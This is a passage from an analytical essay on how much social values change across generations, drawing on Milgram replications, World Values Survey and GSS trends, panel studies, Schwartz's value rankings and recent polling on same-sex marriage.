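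The newest Polish experiment appears in Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). In the version closest to Milgram's, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. When volunteers first taught the actor the material, 31 of 40 did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. To reduce stress, the researchers left out the actor's final demand for release, so their volunteers had less reason to stop than Milgram's or Burger's. Nobody ran the experiment in Poland in the 1960s, so the Polish results cannot show whether Poles have changed.

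Small changes in the set-up of Milgram's experiment affect obedience more than half a century seems to have. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's versions, with 740 participants, and found that 44% obeyed fully, far fewer than in the famous version. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which average obedience was 55% in versions where stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, and 11% where it didn't. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) adds that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience. Modern people can therefore look more or less obedient than those of 1962, depending on which version they are compared with.

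The repeats of Milgram's experiment rule out a collapse in this kind of obedience, but they don't show that the survey answers were meaningless. A mother who stops choosing "strict obedience" for her children has changed her idea of a good upbringing, but she may still find it hard to contradict a professor in person. Milgram's volunteers had not signed up out of a belief in obeying orders, and many were visibly upset as they carried them out.

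People's predictions about themselves suggest that the gap between values and conduct has also lasted. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm* (2017), people who read a description of the experiment expected to stop obeying sooner than the average person would. Those who already knew Milgram's results expected other people to obey for longer, but their predictions about themselves were no different.

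## How large is the change when all surveyed values are counted?

Interracial marriage, homosexuality and the spanking of children are well-known examples of changing values because opinion on them changed so much. Few people write about survey questions whose answers stayed much the same for fifty years. To estimate the typical change, researchers have to examine a large set of questions, including those on which opinion barely changed.

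### Inglehart's theory and Welzel's index

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey (WVS) for decades, based his theory of value change on two assumptions. The first is that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who have known hunger or war put safety and income first, while those who take safety and income for granted care more about freedom and self-expression. The second is that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. A West German born in 1955 grew up in security. Her parents were just as comfortable by 1970, but they had grown up with depression and war, so under this theory they would tend to keep the priorities they formed then.

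If both assumptions hold, prosperity changes a country's values only decades later, as older people die. The gap between young and old should be wide in countries that grew rich quickly and narrow where living conditions have stayed the same. Values could also move back if a generation grew up poorer or less safe than its parents. The theory fits the surveys of materialists and post-materialists in western Europe, where the differences between cohorts lasted for 35 years.

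Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, argues that people value freedom more as wealth, education and information give them more use for it. He measures this with an index of emancipative values, which combines 12 WVS questions:

| Group | What raises a person's score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | picking independence and imagination as important qualities in children, and not picking obedience |
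| Equality | rejecting the claims that men have more right to scarce jobs, make better political leaders and need university more |
| Choice | rating homosexuality, abortion and divorce as justifiable |
| Voice | giving priority to free speech and to people having more say in government, at work and in their communities |

The index runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the scores for the four groups of questions. Most questions count for a twelfth of the index. If a country's average rating of homosexuality rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and nothing else changed, the index would rise by only about 0.03.

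In the appendix to *Why the Future is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) puts the Western average at 0.60 and the average rise in countries with repeated surveys at 0.002 a year. That is 0.06 over thirty years, roughly one generation. If individual scores have a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.17, the thirty-year rise is about 0.35 SD, much less than the shifts in the best-known cases.

### Have emancipative values risen everywhere?

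Even this modest rise may be confined to part of the world. Foa, Mounk and Klassen (2022), in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, compared the first and latest surveys in countries where these were at least 15 years apart. They looked most closely at 29 countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, had called "partly free" or "not free" in 1995. The average score in these countries rose from 0.35 to 0.36. Scores rose in 19 countries and fell in eight, but 23 of the 29 changed by no more than 0.05. Colombia gained the most (0.14), while Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09.

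Scores rose in countries that were already free in 1995. But these countries hold a shrinking share of the world's people, and when Foa and colleagues weighted each country by its population, they found no clear global trend.

Welzel had published charts showing emancipative values rising almost everywhere for decades, including years before the first WVS in 1981. He had estimated those earlier values from the age gaps in later surveys. For example, if people born in 1940 scored 0.40 in a 2015 survey, he took that as a guide to their country's average in 1975, when they were 35. He then subtracted 0.002 for each year between 1975 and 2015, reasoning that adults also become slightly more emancipative over time. He subtracted less for groups with low scores.

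Much of the rise that the method appears to find comes from its own assumptions. Suppose that old and young people in some country both score 0.36 in 2015. The yearly subtraction still gives an estimate of 0.31 for 1975, so the chart shows a rise. The line would be flat if the old scored about 0.05 higher than the young, but this is rare. Foa and colleagues therefore overstate the problem only slightly when they write that any data treated this way would show a rising trend. The method also treats every age gap as a difference between cohorts, although ageing might explain part of it. In several large developing countries, including Pakistan and Nigeria, it produced rising estimates where scores in real surveys fell. It also implied that present-day Saudis are more liberal about gender, democracy and human rights than Swedes were between the world wars.

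Welzel defended the method by noting that his estimates correlate at 0.95 with real scores in the 446 cases where both exist. This is weaker support than it seems, because most of the variation is between countries. Estimates that gave Sweden a high score and Pakistan a low one in every year would also correlate strongly with the real scores but contain no information about change.

In their reply, *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) maintain that a generational shift towards emancipative values is happening worldwide. A chart in their appendix shows average real survey scores rising from 1990 to 2019 in both democracies and autocracies, though more steeply in democracies. Part of the disagreement with their critics may come from the two sides' different classifications of countries, and part from whether a change as small as 0.01 counts as a rise. Both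 sides agree that scores rose in established democracies and rose less, if at all, under other governments.

The size of the change also depends on which questions are counted. Foa and colleagues built 20,000 alternative versions of Welzel's index by drawing questions at random from longer lists on the same four themes. Averaged across countries, these versions rose only about half as much as the original. This suggests that answers to Welzel's 12 questions changed more than answers to most others. It does not prove that his index exaggerates the growth of emancipative values, because some of the substitute questions measure something different, such as whether incomes should be more equal or whether competition is good.

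### What happens when researchers count every question?

In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (2022), the sociologist Michael Hout examined every General Social Survey (GSS) question asked at least four times over at least twenty years, except those about background details and relatives. This gave him 283 measures for 1972 to 2018, of which 224 were opinions or attitudes. He counted a trend as liberal if answers moved towards those that self-described liberals tend to give.

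| Direction of change, 224 opinions and attitudes | Between early and recent cohorts | Within cohorts over time |
|---|---|---|
| More liberal | 62% | 51% |
| More conservative | 5% | 11% |
| No trend | 7% | 12% |
| Neither liberal nor conservative | 26% | 26% |

The direction of change was therefore fairly consistent, but the typical change was small. For each measure, Hout calculated the correlation between people's answers and the combination of their birth year and the survey year. The median correlation was 0.18, which means the two years together account for about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in answers to a typical question. For the morality of same-sex relations, one of the attitudes that changed most, the correlation was 0.37 and the share about 14%.

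These correlations can be converted into rough estimates of how far the national average shifted. If all the change came from cohort replacement, a correlation of 0.18 would imply a shift of about 0.35 SD between 1972 and 2018. If people of all ages had moved together, it would imply about 0.6 SD. The same arithmetic gives 0.7 to 1.3 SD for same-sex relations, close to the latent shifts of 0.7 and 1.4 SD estimated from two different answers to that question. The lasting change on a typical question was probably near or below the low end of its range, because cohorts differed more than years did on 69% of the measures and temporary ups and downs also raise the correlation.

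Attitudes changed most on same-sex marriage, free speech for gay people and atheists, and the legalisation of marijuana. Support for legal marijuana rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, a latent shift of 1.4 SD. Attitudes on several of the most heated political disputes changed very little. Of the 283 measures, abortion ranked 237th by size of change and gun regulation 251st. The abortion result fits Rainey and Jackson's finding that generations hardly differ on the issue.

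Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey extended the count beyond the United States, using 56 WVS questions on subjects from euthanasia to imagination in children. They measured how answers to each question changed between the first and last surveys, up to four decades apart, in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Most answers barely changed, especially in Mexico and South Africa, and only a few shifted by more than 0.8 SD. The justifiability of homosexuality was the only question with a large change in most of the countries. Other large shifts had local causes. For example, Argentines' confidence in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the former military rulers.

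These counts leave out some of the most complete changes, because survey organisations sometimes drop a question when nearly everybody gives the same answer. More than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later so few did that the GSS dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey (2020) recount in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. Hout notes that the survey also dropped several older questions about race. No modern survey has tracked opinion on legal slavery or public torture, because these were settled before polling began. The counts are therefore a good guide only to how much opinion moved on questions that stayed open between the 1970s and the 2010s.

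The eight countries are also an unusual group. They do not include China, India or any country with a Muslim majority, and in much of the world emancipative values changed even less.

### How much can cohort replacement explain?

Generational replacement shifts national averages slowly, because the average birth year of GSS respondents advances by about nine years a decade. Suppose that people born fifty years apart differ by 0.5 SD on some question and that nobody changes their mind as an adult. The national average would then move by 0.09 SD a decade, or 0.27 SD in thirty years. For the average to move by a full SD in thirty years, people born fifty years apart would have to differ by almost 1.9 SD. Gaps that wide are rare, so when opinion moves that fast, many adults have usually changed their answers.

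Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey turn their comparison of two statistical models into a ratio that they call τ (tau):

τ = variation explained by cohort alone ÷ variation explained by cohort and change within cohorts

In their simulated examples, τ was 0.98 when no cohort ever changed its views, 0.72 when cohorts differed and also changed their views, and 0.07 when all cohorts started with the same opinion and changed together. In the real data, τ tended to be high for questions about homosexuality, abortion, euthanasia and divorce where views on these had changed a lot, and low for questions about confidence in institutions and raising children.

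The researchers suspected that people rarely reconsider opinions on subjects they avoid discussing. They asked 802 people in the eight countries how hard others in their country would find it to discuss each question. Subjects rated harder to discuss had a somewhat higher τ, by about 0.15 for each standard deviation of difficulty. Overall, opinions on these subjects had not changed more or less than opinions on easier ones.

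A high τ does not mean that replacement caused an equally large share of a trend. For American opinion on homosexuality, τ is about 0.67, yet Kranjac and Wagmiller attributed more of the rise in acceptance to change within cohorts than to replacement. τ measures how well year of birth predicts individual answers, including the differences between young and old in any one survey. Year of birth also picks up some of the effect of time, since people born in 1990 could only answer recent surveys, after opinion had shifted. Kranjac and Wagmiller's breakdown better explains why the national average moved.

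### Do adults change their minds?

Researchers can test Inglehart's assumption that values settle early by surveying the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which each person answered 183 questions three times over four years. If people really changed their minds between the first and second interviews, their second answers should predict their third better than their first do. If they hold a settled view but sometimes answer carelessly or according to a passing mood, their first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

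Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. They did find some on whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of these differences had been temporary, about 129 people would have kept the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The number of people who changed their minds for good could be about twice as high, because some of them would be among the 129, but it would still be below 2% of the sample. The researchers estimate that lasting change was below 1% of the sample for most questions and never above 5%.

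A second method gave a similar result. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reports 536 tests on the same panels. Settled views fitted the answers better in 71% of the tests, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. The three measures that showed lasting change in every panel were all behaviours: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

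These results are weaker evidence against adult change than they appear. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, only 2% would have done so after four years, but 15% would have after thirty. Kiley and Vaisey's first method compares people with one another, so it cannot detect a shift that moves everybody by the same amount. It might therefore miss some of the movement that changes a national average.

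Longer panels do show lasting change, but it is small. The sociologist Philipp Lersch, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which followed people for decades. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a model with lasting adult change fitted 297 of the measures better than one without it, but people moved by only about 0.07 SD per decade on average, which would amount to 0.2 SD in thirty years. Edelmann and colleagues' own analysis of 609 questions also found that change within a person was common but small compared with the lasting differences between people.

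The same average change can come from a small change in many people or a large change in a few. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) point out in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that the earlier studies could not distinguish between the two.

The clearest evidence that adults can change their values substantially comes from attitudes to homosexuality. In *The Rhythm of Modernization* (2021), Raül Tormos found that cohorts in rich democracies, including Sweden, became considerably more accepting as they grew older. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found the same change but give more weight to the differences between cohorts. Inglehart's assumption that values settle early seems roughly right on most questions, but some of the largest shifts are exceptions.

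### Countries have moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev studied answers to 40 WVS questions in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Countries' averages spread further apart on 27 of the questions, so countries were not all moving in the same direction at the same speed. The spread grew by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

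On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions, as Australia and Pakistan did on obedience in children. On others, one country moved while another changed little. For example, Australians' average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. Acceptance of choices such as divorce grew in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but was stable on average in Asia and Africa.

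Part of the divergence may reflect where countries started. In the early 1980s, people in most of the surveyed countries thought homosexuality was seldom or never justifiable, so national averages were bunched near the bottom of the scale and had to spread out once some countries became more accepting. The set of countries surveyed also changed over time, but the divergence remained when Jackson and Medvedev looked only at countries surveyed several times. It slowed after about 2000, and in a fixed group of 33 countries the differences were no larger in the 2010s than in the 2000s. None of these figures include the WVS round that began in 2024.

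Richer countries had the most distinctive values, and neighbouring countries became more alike. Large shifts in values between generations are therefore best documented in rich Western countries and their neighbours, and it would be a mistake to assume they are typical of humanity.

### Generations, countries and individuals compared

The gaps between countries are often larger than the gaps between generations. The Western average on Welzel's index is 0.24 points above the average of the 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995. A country changing by 0.06 points a generation would need four generations to cover that distance. British views on obedience in children changed unusually fast, by 1.2 SD in 24 years, but Nigeria and Japan were 2.1 SD apart on the same question in the latest completed WVS round.

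Individuals in the same country also differ widely. If opinion follows a bell curve, two random people from one population are 1.1 SD apart on average. On a typical GSS question, that is about three times the lower estimate for the change in the American average over 46 years. Two young Americans will often disagree more with each other than the average young American does with the average old one.

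The table puts these shifts on one scale. The last column shows the change per thirty years, so that short and long series can be compared. The figures for broad sets of questions are rougher, and those for emancipative values assume an SD of 0.17 among individuals. Many of the famous cases moved about 1 SD in a generation, while the typical surveyed attitude in the United States moved by 0.2 to 0.4 SD.

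| What changed | Where and when | Total shift | Shift per 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Black–white marriage | United States, 1958–2021 | 3.3 SD | 1.6 SD |
| Less emphasis on obedience in children | Britain, 1998–2022 | 1.2 SD | 1.5 SD |
| Support for legal marijuana | United States, 1987–2018 | 1.4 SD | 1.3 SD |
| Support for same-sex marriage | United States, 1996–2022 | 1.2 SD | 1.3 SD |
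| Acceptance of homosexuality | Britain, 1981–2022 | 1.6 SD | 1.2 SD |
| Willingness to vote for a Black president | United States, 1958–2020 | 2.1 SD | 1.0 SD |
| Less approval of physical punishment | Sweden, 1965–2011 | 1.5 SD | 1.0 SD |
| Emphasis on independence in children | Muncie, Indiana, 1924–1978 | 1.4 SD | 0.8 SD |
| Willingness to vote for a woman president | United States, 1937–2019 | 2.0 SD | 0.7 SD |
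| Less support for men earning and women keeping house | United States, 1977–2024 | 0.9 SD | 0.6 SD |
| Having no religion, at age 17 or 18 | United States, late 1970s–early 2010s | 0.5 SD | 0.5 SD |
| Emancipative values, countries with repeated surveys | average pace | – | about 0.35 SD |
| Typical GSS question | United States, 1972–2018 | 0.35–0.6 SD | 0.2–0.4 SD |
| Less acceptance of extramarital sex | United States, 1973–2012 | 0.4 SD | 0.3 SD |
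| Less support for the death penalty | United States, 1936–2026 | 0.25 SD | 0.1 SD |
| Emancipative values, countries not fully free in 1995 | 29 countries, since 1990 | under 0.1 SD | about 0.1 SD or less |

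## Which values have stayed nearly the same?

American opinion on abortion and gun control has barely changed in fifty years. These are attitudes to particular issues, and the broad aims behind them, such as safety, pleasure or other people's welfare, might change even less. Psychologists have asked people how much these aims matter to them, and anthropologists have looked for moral rules that all societies share.

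### A ranking that most societies share

Shalom Schwartz's theory divides values into ten kinds by the goal each serves. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked people to rate several dozen specific values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), then averaged the ratings for each kind. The table gives the average order of the ten kinds in 13 countries, using samples roughly representative of the public or of part of it.

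| Rank | Value | What it means to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | caring for the people close to you |
| 2= | Self-direction | thinking and choosing for yourself |
| 2= | Universalism | caring for all people and for nature |
| 4 | Security | wanting safety and stability |
| 5 | Conformity | avoiding acts that upset others or break social rules |
| 6 | Achievement | wanting success by society's standards |
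| 7 | Hedonism | wanting pleasure |
| 8 | Stimulation | wanting excitement and novelty |
| 9 | Tradition | keeping up the customs of your culture or religion |
| 10 | Power | wanting status and control over people and resources |

On average, about 14,000 teachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54 also rated benevolence highest and power lowest. In all three sets of samples, a typical country's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average for the other countries.

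The clearest exceptions were the Black African teachers and students and the students from Fiji and the Philippines. These groups put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Some of them gave less reliable answers than the other samples, but they all departed from the usual order in the same way.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order of values exists because societies need it. Children learn first to cooperate within a family, so every society teaches benevolence early and often. Universalism matters mainly when people deal with strangers, and it can threaten a group's unity in a conflict with outsiders. Schwartz and Bardi consider this explanation plausible but say there is no definitive evidence for it.

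People may also rank power last because wanting it looks bad. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people who were more eager to make a good impression did not rate values differently from others. But that comparison could not detect a bias that everyone shared.

Two sets of values can differ greatly even when they correlate at 0.9. If security fell from fourth place to seventh and hedonism rose from seventh to fourth, the new order would still have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the old one, though many people would call that a major change in a society's values. The teachers and students differed significantly on eight of the ten values, although their average ratings correlated at 0.93.

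The samples also show agreement between countries, which is indirect evidence that values are stable over time. Finland and China differ in more ways than Finland in 1970 and Finland in 2000 do. If the order of values holds across such different countries, it would be surprising if it changed greatly within one country in a generation.

### Dutch adults over twelve years

A Dutch panel provides more direct evidence. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. They measured nine of Schwartz's values, leaving out tradition.

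The average correlation between a person's ranking in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.61, which corresponds to each value moving about two places up or down the list. Baby Boomers had the steadiest rankings (0.64) and Millennials the least steady (0.48).

Much of this movement was probably noise. Across people, scores on each value in 2008 correlated at 0.53 with scores in 2009 and at 0.44 with scores in 2020. Most of the mismatch therefore appeared within a year, too short a time for many people to have changed their values much. This fits the American panels, in which most changes of answer were temporary.

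The generations differed greatly on some values and not at all on others. The table compares Millennials (born from 1980 to 1992) with the "Silent Generation" (born from 1925 to 1945). A positive figure means the value mattered more to Millennials, relative to their other values. The 2008 figures are estimates from the researchers' model, and the 2020 figures are calculated from the yearly rates of change in that model.

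| Value | Gap in 2008 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +0.98 | +0.33 |
| Hedonism | +0.55 | +0.66 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Achievement | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| Self-direction | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Security | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Universalism | −0.50 | −0.28 |

Between 2008 and 2020, the largest generational gap, on stimulation, shrank by two-thirds, and the gap on security shrank by three-quarters. The Millennials' average age rose from about 21 to 33 over that time, so most of their taste for excitement seems to have come from being young. Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences in adults' values are mainly generational. Their figures support this for hedonism, where the gap did not close, but not for stimulation or security.

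The paper's abstract lists both achievement and conformity as stable between generations, but in its estimates all three younger generations rated achievement 0.16 to 0.31 lower than the Silent Generation did.

That leaves conformity as the only value on which the generations did not differ, and the evidence for this is weak. The conformity score combines ratings of two words, "polite" and "obedient". In Britain, good manners stayed popular as a quality for children while obedience became much less so, so a steady average could hide a large change in one of them. The stimulation score uses only one phrase, "an exciting life". The panel also included only 106 Millennials, and only about a quarter of those who answered in 2008 completed all seven surveys.

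### Rules that every society seems to praise

Another way to look for constant values is to compare societies that have had little contact with each other. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour, from helping relatives to respecting property.

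The researchers searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies and found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics or norms, in works published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read each paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the predictions, assessed the relevant paragraphs separately, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the 962 final judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness.

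Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each rule, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each rule.

| Rule | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, 256 societies |
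|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 80% |
| Help your group | 73% | 90% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
| Be brave (or generous, in the word counts) | 53% | 81% |
| Defer to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | 15% | 47% |
| Respect others' property | 90% | 78% |

A low figure does not mean that the other societies rejected the rule, because anthropologists may not have written about it. The human readers found more rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases built from anthropologists' reports have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

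The word counts are much weaker evidence than the human readings. In the original 60 societies, word counting flagged 579 paragraphs as about family duty, while human readers had found only 138. Praise and blame also get the same score, so "helping your family is good" counts the same as "helping your family is bad." Alfano and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The researchers also found apparent counter-examples. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and one account of the Bedouin described stealing an enemy's cattle as "an exploit to be proud of". The researchers interpret such cases as one moral rule competing with another. Their theory predicts that people will condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it is usually possible to find a larger form of cooperation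 that would explain the exception.

The more important objection is that praise for a rule doesn't show how much weight people give it or whom it protects. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly people held each rule or what they did when rules conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group, while others did the reverse. They also noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own "each other". A society that punished people for helping slaves escape would therefore count as respecting property.

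Some of the seven rules are broad. "Reciprocity" covers both returning a favour and taking revenge, so a society that requires blood feuds gets the same mark as one that only expects people to pay their debts. The list also omits sexual conduct, although the psychologist Paul Bloom points out in a published comment that no culture is morally indifferent to it. Views of homosexuality are among the fastest-changing attitudes in modern surveys, so leaving sex out makes morality look more constant.

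### Has everyday kindness declined?

Many people think that basic moral standards are slipping. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. On 84% of them, a majority said it was getting worse, and people were no more likely to say so in 2019 than in 1949. Results from 59 other countries were similar. In one survey that Mastroianni and Gilbert ran, Americans rated people in 2020 about 1.1 standard deviations less "kind, honest, nice, and good" than people in the year the respondent was born.

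The psychologists then looked at 107 survey questions about how people currently behave, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020, and their answers hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that moral decline is an illusion. They argue that people hear mostly bad news about the present but forget the bad parts of the past. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* repeated one of their surveys on the belief in decline and confirmed all four of its findings.

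The evidence that behaviour stayed the same is more open to dispute. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critique on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the paper's finding that the survey year explained on average less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. It objects that in one supposedly flat series, the share of Americans who trust other people fell from about 45% to 30% in some fifty years.

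Both descriptions of that series can be right. A steady fall from 45% to 30% explains only about 0.8% of the variation in individual answers, because people disagree so much in any one year. But it is still a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the underlying attitude, about as large as the change on a typical American attitude question. The average figure of 0.3% corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less, which is small. But many of the series are short. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the American questions it examined cover only about 2000 to 2015.

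The critique also suggests that people believe in decline because they judge the present by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste before marriage and avoiding drugs. Americans have become less moral by those standards, but none of the questions that Astral Codex Ten checked was about religion, sex or drugs. This explanation could be right even if people treat their neighbours about as well as they did in 1965, because they may still disagree with their grandparents about much else.

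Steady answers about kindness are also weak evidence that values have stayed the same. People who report being treated with respect are judging by the standards of their day, which may have risen or fallen. The answers also seldom show who receives the kindness. Americans in 1965 could have been as considerate as Americans in 2020 towards their white neighbours but much less considerate towards their Black neighbours.

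### How the description affects the size of the change

In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian philosopher, wrote that a son should do what is right even when it conflicts with his father's wishes. The philosopher David Wong contrasts the two in a comment on Curry and colleagues' paper. Both men believed in loyalty to family, and neither approved of theft. A reader using the paper's codebook could record the same two rules for both men, although the men might give a thief's son opposite advice.

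Suppose that a society moves from Confucius's view to Xunzi's in two generations, and that it also comes to extend its rule against theft to foreigners. A survey of both generations might give these invented results:

| Statement | Grandparents who agree | Grandchildren who agree | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is good to be loyal to your family | 96% | 96% | none |
| It is wrong to steal | 96% | 96% | none |
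| A son should report his father for stealing a neighbour's sheep | 20% | 70% | 1.4 SD |
| Stealing a foreigner's sheep is as bad as stealing a neighbour's | 10% | 60% | 1.5 SD |

A researcher who asked only about the first two statements would conclude that values had not changed, while one who asked the same people about the last two would report shifts as large as the rise in American support for legal marijuana. Only the second researcher's results would help predict whether a thief ends up in court or whether a foreigner's flock is safe.

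Schwartz's questionnaire falls somewhere between these levels of description. The ratings show which values people put above others, so if a society came to put justice for strangers above loyalty to relatives, its ratings might show universalism rising relative to benevolence. But the ratings do not show whom people have in mind when they call equality important. Of the 13 national samples, the one closest to the international average came from employed white people in a South African town, most of whom had presumably spent most of their lives under apartheid. People could evidently rank values in a nearly average way while living in, and perhaps supporting, a system that denied most of the population a vote.

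The end of legal slavery would hardly change a count of societies that praise freedom, because abolition largely extended that old value to more people.

More specific questions can also exaggerate change. If courts used to hang sheep thieves but now fine them, a man today might report his father for stealing a sheep even if he cares about him as much as his grandfather cared about his own father. The survey would show a shift of 1.4 SD even though people still weighed loyalty against honesty in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would have to state the same punishment in the question for both generations. Few long-running surveys do anything like this.

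There is good evidence that people go on praising kindness, loyalty, courage and respect for property. Curry and colleagues found no society that generally condemned any of their seven rules, so there is a limit to how far values have varied. But slaveholders and abolitionists could both stay within that limit, so people who say values drift little need to specify whether they mean what people praise, how they rank those things, or whom they apply them to. The evidence for stability is strongest for the first, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

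## When have generational trends stopped or reversed?

American support for same-sex marriage rose for a quarter of a century but has slipped since 2023. Such setbacks are not new. Homicide rose in most of Europe after 1960, American support for the death penalty has swung back and forth, and emancipative values have fallen in several countries. What a setback implies for the next generation depends on what kind of change it is:

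| Kind of change | What the evidence would look like |
|---|---|
| Pause | The average stays flat or slips a little, and younger cohorts are no more traditional than older ones were at the same age |
| Partisan split | Supporters of one party move back while supporters of the other do not |
| Change imposed by a government | Laws and behaviour change abruptly, whatever people privately think |
| Cohort reversal | People born later hold more traditional views than people born earlier did at the same age |

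### American support for gay rights since 2022

The latest figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026):

| | Earlier figure | May 2026 | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support same-sex marriage, all adults | 71% (2022–23) | 65% | −0.2 SD |
| – Republicans | 55% (2021–22) | 37% | −0.5 SD |
| – Independents | 73% (2022) | 67% | −0.2 SD |
| – Democrats | 87% (2022) | 87% | none |
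| Gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, all adults | 71% (2022) | 62% | −0.2 SD |
| Changing one's gender morally acceptable, all adults | 46% (2021) | 38% | −0.2 SD |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.2 standard deviations between 1996 and 2022, and has since lost about a seventh of that gain. Moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has lost nearly a third of what it had gained since 2001, when Gallup first asked about it.

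Gallup interviewed only 1,001 adults for the 2026 survey, according to FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). Chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points between two polls of that size. But PRRI's much larger survey series shows a similar decline. *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), which draws on more than 22,000 interviews from 2025, reports that support for same-sex marriage fell from 69% in 2022 to 65% in 2025. The decline is probably real, but it may not last. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations also fell between 1974 and 1987, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and then rose faster than ever before.

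In Gallup's data, the fall in support for same-sex marriage is mostly among Republicans. If they are about 28% of adults, an 18-point drop among them would lower the national figure by about 5 points. Some of that drop may have come from people changing party, since a supporter of same-sex marriage who stops calling herself a Republican lowers support among Republicans without changing her mind.

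PRRI, by contrast, found that Republican support for same-sex marriage rose from 34% in 2015 to 49% in 2025, and that the gap between the parties was about as wide in both years. The two organisations use different wording and survey methods, but that does not obviously explain a 12-point difference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the national decline than for the sharp fall among Republicans.

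### Are the youngest adults less accepting than Millennials were?

PRRI's results by age contain some evidence of a cohort reversal. The table shows support for same-sex marriage:

| Age | 2015 | 2025 | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | 67% | −0.1 SD |
| 30–49 | 56% | 68% | +0.3 SD |
| 50–64 | 48% | 63% | +0.4 SD |
| 65 and over | 41% | 61% | +0.5 SD |

The first row compares two almost entirely separate cohorts at ages 18 to 29, since everyone in the 2015 group was at least 28 by 2025. The later cohort was slightly less supportive of same-sex marriage. Many older Americans, meanwhile, changed their minds. Everyone aged 65 or over in 2025 had been at least 55 in 2015, when fewer than half of people in their fifties and older supported same-sex marriage.

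The gap in support between the youngest and oldest adults shrank from 30 points to 6, so cohort replacement can no longer raise the national figure much. If young adults with 67% support replaced a tenth of the population whose support was 61%, total support would rise by only 0.6 points.

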